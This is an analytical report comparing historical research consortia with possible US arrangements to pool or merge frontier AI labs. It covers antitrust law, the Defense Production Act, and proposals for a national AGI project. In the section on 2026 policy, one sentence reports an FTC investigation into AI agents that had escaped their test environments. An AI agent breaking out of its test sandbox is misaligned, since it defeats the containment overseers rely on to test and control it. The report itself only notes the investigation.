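Irwin and Klenow compared six Sematech members with other American companies classified as chipmakers, using data from 1970 to 1993. The members' research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while non-members' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After allowing for differences between companies and years, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. They put the total reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

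They think Sematech's members spent less because they were avoiding duplication. Suppose 14 companies would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine. If Sematech tests it once instead, they save $130 million in total and learn just as much. But suppose three of them had planned to test different machines, and cancelled those tests because they expected Sematech's choice to be good enough. Their spending also falls, but nobody finds out whether another machine was better. The two cases look the same in company accounts, which show how much a company spent but not what it stopped trying.

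Productivity might help tell them apart, since companies that gave up useful research should eventually improve more slowly. Irwin and Klenow looked at output per worker, but it varied too much from year to year to show any effect.

Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the study's results, even with some of the original data, and found that 12 of its 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. They corrected the sample and extended it to 1998. Members still seemed to spend somewhat less on research, but the estimates changed a lot with the choice of companies and years.

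They also argue that sharing can increase research spending. Suppose a new product would bring a company $80 million but needs $60 million of preliminary research and $30 million of further development. No company would start the project alone, because it would lose $10 million. If two companies share the preliminary research, each spends $60 million and earns a $20 million profit. Their combined spending rises from nothing to $120 million, even though they duplicate none of the preliminary research.

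The two studies also disagree about subsidies. Irwin and Klenow argue that if sharing research saves companies from duplicating it, they have enough reason to share without public money. Flamm and Wang reply, citing Arrow, that society may gain more from an invention than the inventor can charge for it, so companies may still do too little research. Data on how much the members spent cannot settle either argument.

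### Which Japanese consortia raised patenting

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied about 145 government-sponsored consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. (Kiyonori Sakakibara, who studied the VLSI project, is a different person.) They counted the members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar companies that had not joined.

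Both groups patented more after a consortium began, perhaps because officials had chosen fields that were already growing. In the strictest comparison, joining a consortium raised a company's American patents in the field by only about 5 percent. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure, since one patent may be worth far more than another.

Consortia produced more patents when their members had expertise in similar technologies and when they did basic research. They seemed to produce fewer when the members sold competing products, but this result did not hold in the strictest test. The size of the budget made little difference, and centralising the research made no clear difference. The finding on centralised research is hard to reconcile with Kiyonori Sakakibara's view that the joint laboratory was the most important reason for the VLSI project's success.

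Members' patenting rose most after the typical consortium had ended. In many consortia, the consortium owned the patents from joint research, so a company with a promising idea had a reason to wait and patent it alone. The delay might also have occurred simply because companies needed time to build on what they had learned.

An earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998), found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more results from it. This finding is closer to Flamm and Wang's example than to Irwin and Klenow's estimate for Sematech.

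### The Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation computer project focused on basic research, but its results were disappointing. MITI set up an institute for it in 1982, with a ten-year plan to develop computers that could reason somewhat as people do. Nine organisations took part, including consumer electronics companies that the VLSI project had left out. According to the National Academies, the institute grew to more than 100 researchers and had a budget of $40 million in 1988.

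The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Its researchers built special machines that could make many of these deductions at once. By 1992 the project had spent over 50 billion yen. Its machines worked but had few users. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper, and the project had not come close to its original aim of human-like reasoning.

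The VLSI project had IBM's expected computer as a target, so its members could tell whether they were catching up. The Fifth Generation project had no such target, and it chose one approach ten years in advance. If that approach was wrong, adding researchers would not have helped, as in the earlier example of three teams that rely on one principle. But the companies continued to develop conventional computers separately, so the project's failure did them little harm. A single merged computer maker might have staked its products on the project's approach.

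### What AI labs share now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on how to test advanced AI models and manage their risks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety researchers, far less than Sematech's annual budget. The forum does not develop models, so it is more like an industry association than the VLSI laboratory.

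A government agency can test rival models without passing one company's secrets to another. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

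The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme that President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models so that researchers can use them together. The department soon announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies can provide AI to the same scientists without showing each other how they train their models, so the programme pools the use of AI more than its development.

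### What they could pool without merging

Security is one of the easier functions to share. If hackers or foreign spies find a way into one lab, the others will want to know how, and they lose little by reporting similar attacks. Labs could also develop common standards for secure data centres, much as Sematech's members worked on equipment they all needed. A lab would be more reluctant to describe its defences to rivals in detail, or to report a successful theft, which might alarm customers and investors.

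Rivals could also share the cost of evaluation, including difficult tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Common tests would make results easier to compare. Labs would most want to hide the weaknesses of unreleased models from rivals, so a neutral tester would probably learn more. But if every lab relied on the same tests, a dangerous ability that those tests missed could go unnoticed at all of them. Several independent groups of testers would be safer, even if they duplicated some work.

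Safety research seems to suit a consortium because much of it is basic research and the labs have similar expertise. But safety research can also improve products. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then became one of the main ways to make chatbots useful. Labs may therefore share methods for detecting deception more readily than methods for making a model follow instructions.

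Computing power is harder to pool than knowledge because two labs cannot use the same chip at the same time. A shared data centre would save money mainly by using idle capacity, and labs that are short of chips have little of it. The labs would also have to agree on whose work takes priority, and a request for a large block of time could reveal a lab's plans. A smaller centre reserved for safety research and testing would avoid most of these problems.

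AI labs have the strongest reasons to withhold their training methods, data and models. The VLSI companies could share basic research because each still had to turn it into products and build factories. A new training method might improve a rival's model within months, so labs can share less research before it affects competition. The leading lab would also give away more than it received.

Both chip consortia had a foreign competitor to unite them: IBM for the Japanese companies, and Japan for the American ones. American AI labs may see Chinese companies in the same way, but their closest competitors are often each other. The labs could still pool most security and testing work. A merger could also combine their best models and largest training runs, but the labs would be much less likely to agree to this in a consortium.

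## Legal analysis: how the United States could arrange a merger of AI labs

Rival AI labs can share security research without merging, but to merge they would need a way past American antitrust law. The government could decline to sue, pass a special law, broker the deal, seize the companies or use its defence production powers. Some of these routes would leave others free to challenge the merger, even years later.

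### The antitrust obstacle

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans a company from buying another where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" (U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*). Because of the word "may", plaintiffs can sue before prices rise. Federal enforcers have recently brought more cases under section 7 than under any other antitrust provision, according to *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law*.

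Judges usually start with market shares. In guidelines issued in 2023, the federal agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the measure of concentration that Carril and Duggan used by more than 0.01, to a level above 0.18. A merger of two labs with 20 percent of the market each would add 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.08. The labs could dispute the definition of the market, since their shares of coding tools, consumer chatbots and business software differ widely. It would be harder to argue that the country needs the merger, because Section 7 has no exception for national security, and in 1963 the Supreme Court refused to weigh a bank merger's wider economic benefits against its harm to competition.

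Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can extend this by months by asking for more information. If they do nothing, the companies may merge, but the agencies can still sue later. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over shares in General Motors that it had begun buying 40 years earlier. An administration that supports a merger of the labs therefore cannot promise them that a later one will not challenge it.

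It also cannot stop others from suing. In 2019 a group of states sued to block the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint, which the Justice Department was willing to accept on conditions. The states lost, but the companies had to wait for the trial. Private parties can also sue if the loss of competition would hurt them. A door maker persuaded the courts to make its supplier, JELD-WEN, sell a factory acquired in a 2012 merger, although the Justice Department had reviewed the merger twice without challenging it. AI labs have many business customers who might also sue.

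### Clearance on security grounds

The closest precedent for approving a harmful merger on security grounds is United Launch Alliance (ULA). In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which made the only American rockets suitable for the government's larger satellites, agreed to combine their launch businesses. The FTC concluded that this would create a monopoly, but approved the deal in October 2006 after the Defense Department argued that a joint company would give it more reliable access to space.

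The FTC's conditions addressed the deal's side effects but did not restore competition between the two rockets. ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, its parents had to consider other companies' rockets fairly, and both ULA and its parents had to keep rivals' confidential information from spreading.

SpaceX, then a young company, had sued to stop the deal. The courts dismissed its case because it did not yet have a rocket that could compete for these launches. A small AI lab might have the same problem if it challenged a merger of its largest rivals, though those rivals' customers would not.

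ULA's rockets were very reliable, but launches became expensive, and the Pentagon also paid the company close to $1 billion a year to keep its launch sites and staff ready. SpaceX sued again in 2014, this time over a large order the air force had given ULA without competition. The air force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 and the next year awarded the company an $83 million contract to launch a satellite. The air force said this was about 40 percent less than ULA had been charging. By the end of 2016, ULA was offering its basic Atlas V rocket for $109 million, also well below its earlier prices.

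This suggests that the monopoly had raised prices, although SpaceX also had a cheaper design. Nine years passed before a competitor won certification. The harm would last as long in AI only if new labs found it equally hard to catch up.

The government was also almost the only customer for ULA's launches, so few others had a reason to sue once the Pentagon approved the deal. More than a billion people use AI, so many more could have a reason to sue over a merger of AI labs.

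### An Act of Congress

Congress can remove the antitrust obstacle altogether. By the early 1940s Postal Telegraph was losing money and depended on government loans, while its larger rival, Western Union, was losing business to the telephone. In March 1943 Congress passed a law allowing domestic telegraph companies to merge if the Federal Communications Commission found that the merger was in the public interest. Western Union absorbed Postal that October.

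Congress protected the jobs of longer-serving employees for several years. It also required Western Union to give up its international cables, but the company did not complete the sale until 1963, so even a condition in a statute can be slow to take effect. The merger removed the duplicate telegraph offices but could not save the industry, because customers kept moving to the telephone.

The 1943 law permitted a merger but did not compel one. Congress went further with the railways in 1973, when it passed a law to move the lines of Penn Central and several other bankrupt railways into a new company, Conrail, which began running trains in 1976. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because the former owners could still sue for full payment. The government eventually paid about $2.1 billion for Penn Central's property.

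A similar law for AI labs could override state antitrust law and bar private suits, which no federal agency can do by itself. But it would be harder to pass. Postal Telegraph and Penn Central were failing, so their owners had little to lose, whereas the leading AI labs are growing and can afford to lobby against it.

Foreign authorities could still object to a merger that American law allowed. In 1997 the FTC cleared Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas without conditions. The European Commission accepted it only after Boeing agreed not to enforce exclusive supply contracts with three American airlines. A merged AI company could in theory ignore such demands, but it would risk fines and the loss of its European customers.

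### The Navy as broker

A government department can bring companies together without a special law, as the US Navy did with the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance radio transmitters to the British Marconi company and its subsidiary, American Marconi. Naval officers feared that Britain would dominate radio as it already dominated undersea cables, and asked General Electric not to sell. With their encouragement, General Electric formed RCA that October and used it to take over American Marconi.

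Congress had recently declined to give the Navy control of radio, so the officers used other forms of pressure. The Navy had taken over American Marconi's stations during the war and still held many of them. The company had poor prospects under British control because it lacked the new transmitters and the government opposed it.

RCA then made agreements with General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse to pool their radio patents and divide up the business. An admiral attended RCA's board meetings on behalf of the government. The Justice Department nevertheless sued the companies in 1930 for restraining competition. In a settlement two years later, General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA, and the partners agreed to make their patent licences non-exclusive.

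In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled on a case about oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. The court held that officials' tacit approval did not excuse a breach of antitrust law, because Congress had laid down a specific procedure for granting immunity. AI labs that merged because a cabinet secretary asked them to would have the same problem.

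### Seizure and its price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman could not do this without authority from Congress. Congress had considered granting a similar power in 1947 and decided against it. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's authorisation and weakest when it conflicts with Congress's wishes.

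A president who seized AI labs would probably have less legal support than Truman had. The original Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 let the president requisition property, though Truman had not used that power. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A 1948 law still allows the president to take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But Congress wrote that law with factories and mines in mind, and it doesn't let the president merge the companies that own them.

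If Congress authorised a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners just compensation, which normally means market value. In 1949, the Supreme Court held that the owners of a laundry the army had taken over during the Second World War could also claim for the loss of their customers. Much of an AI lab's value lies in its customers and models, so the government would have to pay for more than buildings and computers.

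Acquiring the labs would be very expensive. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. At ten times annualised revenue, a multiple chosen only for illustration, Anthropic alone would cost $680 billion. The government would also have to honour or renegotiate the company's contracts for about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. By comparison, the fund that pays for DPA programmes may carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

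### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The DPA's limited defence against antitrust suits comes from section 708. It protects competitors that work together under a voluntary agreement, which the president has to initiate. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and can delegate the next steps to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
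2. That official consults the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's permission to approach them.
3. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, after giving the public notice.
4. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and someone must keep a full transcript. The public may attend unless the subject is confidential.
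5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and that doing without one would not work either.

An agreement lasts five years, and the government can renew it by repeating the last step. The companies also need approval for each plan of action, a document describing how they will carry out the agreement.

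The nuclear fuel industry recently went through this procedure in eight months. In August 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* (2025) announced a consortium to reduce American dependence on foreign enriched uranium. The Justice Department made its antitrust finding on 12 December, according to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025). It approved a revised agreement and the plans of action the following April, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE consortium begins new initiative aimed at growing fuel cycle*.

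The nuclear companies work under close supervision. Exchange Monitor reports that antitrust officials sit on the consortium's steering committee and that members must keep all related records for five years. It also reports that the consortium is open to any domestic private company.

The munitions industry is at an earlier stage. On 11 June 2026 President Donald Trump found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains might prevent the country from making enough missiles and other munitions, and delegated to the secretary of war the power to arrange agreements (Federal Register (2026)). The Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi told a conference that even this first step had taken nine months. He said an agreement would let competitors discuss shortages of parts such as rocket motors and "essentially collude, for want of a better term", according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief*.

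### Could section 708 cover a merger?

Read literally, section 708 might cover a full merger. The defence applies to any action companies take to carry out an approved agreement, and an agreement could in principle provide for several labs to transfer their models, computers and staff to a joint company. The defence covers suits under the Clayton Act and similar state laws, so it would deal with two of the labs' main problems.

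But most of the section makes sense only if the companies remain separate. The attorney general and the FTC must monitor an agreement to protect competition among its members, and either the attorney general or the official in charge can end it at any time. The companies have no legal protection for anything they do after that. Competitors that share a data centre can go back to using their own, but a merged company would find it very hard to split back into three labs after five years.

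The attorney general's finding would be another difficulty. If the aim was better security or a single large training run, the labs could probably achieve it through a consortium, and the government would have to explain why that was not enough. To use the defence in court, the companies would have to prove that the merger was within the scope of the agreement and that officials had actively supervised it. They would lose the defence if an opponent showed that they had acted to violate antitrust law.

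Section 708 is therefore much better suited to a joint project than to a merger. A government that wanted both could start with a joint project, in which the labs would share much of what had made them competitors, and later ask Congress to approve a merger.

### Priority orders and the dispute with Anthropic

Title I of the DPA gives the president power to compel companies. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines what the government could lawfully demand.

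The least controversial power under Title I of the Defense Production Act is to put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. If Anthropic had too few computers to serve everyone, it might have to serve the Pentagon first. Title I also allows the president to make companies accept contracts, and to allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have rarely used this allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

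Rozenshtein thinks much depends on whether the government is asking for a product the company already sells. Some federal agencies believe they can order products a company does not normally make, but the act does not clearly say so. A regulation generally lets companies refuse orders for things they do not supply.

The Pentagon could argue that Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein finds neither argument conclusive but thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. Such an order might also violate freedom of speech, if courts regard a company's training choices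 as expression.

A forced merger would go further than either demand. Title I covers contracts, materials, services and facilities, but does not provide for transferring a company's shares. The government might instead try to allocate scarce AI chips to a single project, which would leave the labs outside it short of computing power. The president can control a material's distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Courts have also become reluctant to read sweeping powers into vague laws.

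Two labs that merged to comply with a Title I order could also face an antitrust suit under section 7. A company that obeys a DPA order generally owes no damages for doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But according to the U.S. Code, only section 708 of the act gives a defence under the antitrust laws.

Hegseth's threat to Anthropic may matter more than whether the law supports it. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if Anthropic would give way rather than risk losing. By the time Hegseth issued the threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

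### Whether the act is in force

In early December 2026 the whole act was in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. A temporary spending law had moved the expiry date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Section 708 is permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains, so voluntary agreements do not depend on renewal. Title I must be renewed, and when it lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

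A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the expiring powers until September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. The bill would limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so this limit might not restrain a determined president. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit control over a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension, so any allocation of AI chips to a national project would be temporary.

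### Other pressure on the labs in 2026

After Hegseth's deadline passed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic went to court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Rozenshtein had already noticed that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Anthropic a risk while threatening to use a law meant for products the country cannot do without.

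Next, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A lab can lose a great deal of business in nineteen days without its best products. Export control decisions are also largely exempt from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company has fewer ways to resist them than to resist a DPA order.

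Neither power is meant for arranging mergers. But a lab that needs permission to release each new model has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government, as Japanese firms did when MITI controlled their access to foreign currency. Officials could offer quicker approval to labs that joined a national project. A lab could challenge a written condition of this kind in court as a misuse of a power Congress granted for another purpose, but an informal hint would be harder to challenge.

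### The slowdown suit and talks on safety

Labs may face antitrust suits even without merging. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

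Competitors break the law by agreeing to limit what they offer, but courts do not infer an agreement merely because companies say or do similar things, so the subscribers need evidence that the companies coordinated. If the labs did agree to delay new models, the case against them would be much stronger, because customers would be paying for a product that the labs had jointly decided not to improve.

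Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman is probably right about much of this work. Sharing information about attacks or testing methods does little to restrict competition. A 1984 law, later extended, also requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research. Under the same law, companies that notify the government of a joint project owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit. Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement to pause, because a pause would restrict what the labs sell. Guidance would not stop customers or states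 from suing over a pause, but an approved agreement under section 708 would give the labs a defence. The government would have to initiate and supervise that agreement, so it would also have a say in when the pause ended.

### Who would have to agree

Unless Congress compelled a merger, the companies would have to agree to it. American company law generally requires approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of the votes. At several AI labs, very few people control those votes.

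At Anthropic, a merger would depend mainly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes their powers under the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects most of the board. The co-founders jointly control one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. If that includes mergers, as it normally would, the founders could approve a merger against the wishes of every other shareholder, or block one that all the others wanted. The directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose a merger.

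The founders lose this control if the number of founders in their holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it. A government that wanted Anthropic in a national project would therefore have to persuade the founders and the directors, and public investors could do little to help or hinder it.

After OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025, a nonprofit foundation had the power to appoint the company's board, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions to protect the foundation's mission. The attorneys general could object to a merger that weakened that mission, even if the federal government supported it. Google's lab is part of a much larger company, Alphabet, which could transfer the lab without a shareholder vote as long as it was not selling nearly all of Alphabet's assets. But the lab relies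 on Google's chips and data centres, so Alphabet would also have to hand over some of these or agree to keep supplying them.

Even if every board and shareholder approved a merger, the researchers it was meant to bring together could still leave. California, where several of the largest labs are based, bans most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

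## Argument and forecast: proposals for a single US AGI project

Since 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, a commission that advises Congress, a consultancy and a group of forecasters have each described a US government programme to build AGI. Commentators often call such a programme an "AI Manhattan Project", but only some of the descriptions include merging the labs.

### What would happen to the labs

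In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted something close to a state-brokered merger in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government AGI project to begin by 2027 or 2028 and the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his). He thought the government would probably form a joint venture with the labs and the large cloud companies, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalise the labs. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

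By December 2026, part of this forecast looked right. The government had persuaded OpenAI to delay one model and forced Anthropic to withdraw two. But the labs had not merged, and Aschenbrenner's description of them as startups no longer fit, since Anthropic had taken in $17 billion in a single quarter.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). It suggested long contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supply. The government could do both while the companies kept competing, so the programme would not require a merger.

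Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the State Department, spent 12 months on *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. The report examines how a national project could succeed or fail, with much attention to security.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives the most detailed picture of a forced consolidation. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The other companies survive, so this is more a transfer of computers than a merger.

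### US policy in 2026

The administration likes the Manhattan Project comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons. But his department's Genesis Mission does not merge the participating companies.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

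*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no budget or legal powers. It therefore cannot order a merger, but it does bring together officials whose help a broker would need, because the FTC reviews mergers and the Pentagon could offer contracts. However, Ferguson was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

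A few days before the announcement, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk had signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. It set no penalties or deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan. If companies can refuse such a limited accord, the government would need much stronger pressure to get them to give up their independence.

Officials have also discussed taking shares in the labs. In June 2026 Trump confirmed he was considering ways to make the public "a partner" in AI companies. Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own 50 percent. In July BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed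 giving the government 5 percent and had proposed that its rivals do the same. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

With 5 percent of each lab, the government could not vote through a merger as China's SASAC did with its train makers. Even half the ordinary shares might not be enough at Anthropic, where the founders' special share outvotes the rest. Small stakes could still create a conflict of interest, because the treasury would gain if the labs merged and raised their prices, while other officials were supposed to enforce antitrust law.

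### Pooling and the speed of progress

The four main arguments for a single project are that it would build AGI sooner, reduce racing, keep its secrets better, and put a dangerous technology under public control. Supporters need not accept all four. Aschenbrenner, for example, thinks security alone would justify the project.

The argument about speed starts from computing power, because labs have mostly improved their models by training them with more of it. Suppose three labs have equal computing power, which grows fourfold a year at each lab. A project that pooled all three would start with three times as much computing power as any one of them. A single lab would reach that level after *t* years, where 4ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ln 3 ÷ ln 4 = 0.79 years, or 9.5 months. If computing power grew fivefold a year, the head start would be 8.2 months.

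The labs can gain these months only once, because they cannot pool the same computers again. How much they gain depends on how unequal they are and how fast the gap between them would have widened. The table shows the gain in months.

| Pooled power, compared with the largest lab | Threefold yearly growth | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 2.5 times | 10.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
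| 3 times | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| 5 times | 17.6 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

If one lab already has half of all the computing power, pooling only doubles that lab's share. The consolidation in *AI 2027* multiplies OpenBrain's computing power by 2.5. Pooling gains more time when computing power is growing slowly, so a shortage of chips or electricity would strengthen the case for it.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that pooling would give the largest US project four to five times as much computing power, a gain of about a year. If the government added spending equal to the Apollo moon programme's peak share of the economy, or about $244 billion a year, they thought the project could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-4 by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity,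 more than New York City uses on average.

Private spending has since made that budget look less exceptional. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, which equals more than three years of spending at Berg and Ho's Apollo rate, though its contracts run for years and much of the capacity will serve customers. The British state offered computer and aircraft firms money they could not easily raise elsewhere. AI labs can raise private capital on a large scale, so a government project would add less to what they can already buy.

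The project could gain more time by turning customers away. Suppose each of the three equal labs uses 40 percent of its computing power for research and 60 percent for customers. Pooling alone would give the project three times one lab's research power, and moving the customers' share to research would raise that to 7.5 times. At fourfold annual growth, that increase is worth about 17 months. But the project would lose the revenue that helps pay for the next chips, so Congress would have to replace it.

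More computing power also does not shorten every step. Berg and Ho note that labs run many smaller experiments before a very large training run, and some of these must run in sequence. The labs also use different chips, including Google's own, and would have to adapt their software to train one model on all of them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson add that a central project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less.

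Supporters can reply that the labs would pool ideas as well as chips. Each has probably solved problems that still hold up the others, and a merger would let all of them use the best method at once. The project could also keep several research teams to preserve different approaches. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a separate team for each line of safety research.

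The memory chip maker Elpida is a useful warning because chip makers, like AI labs, fell behind when they delayed. NEC and Hitachi pooled their factories and engineers in Elpida, then hesitated over investment while it lost most of its market share. AI changes even faster than memory chips did. If combining the labs delayed their research by six months, the gain of 9.5 months would shrink to 3.5.

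### Racing at home and with China

A lab that fears losing to a rival may cut its safety tests short. In a single project, nobody would have to worry about a domestic competitor releasing a model first. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the United States may want to "spend" some of its lead over China on safety, and that separate labs could do this only if they coordinated. Coordinating would be hard, since customers have already sued them for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

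Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging the labs would reduce racing much. Teams within one project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate labs. But regulators would have to keep up with a technology they barely understand, and Forethought lists this as one reason its analysis could be wrong. Competition between labs can also improve safety, because a lab gains from finding faults in its rivals' systems or from appearing more responsible than they do. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

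The effect on the American lead over China is less certain. If American labs are six months ahead and pooling gains them another nine, they could spend more than a year on safety work and still finish first. But if China responds by pooling its own labs and also gains nine months, the American lead returns to six months and both countries are moving faster.

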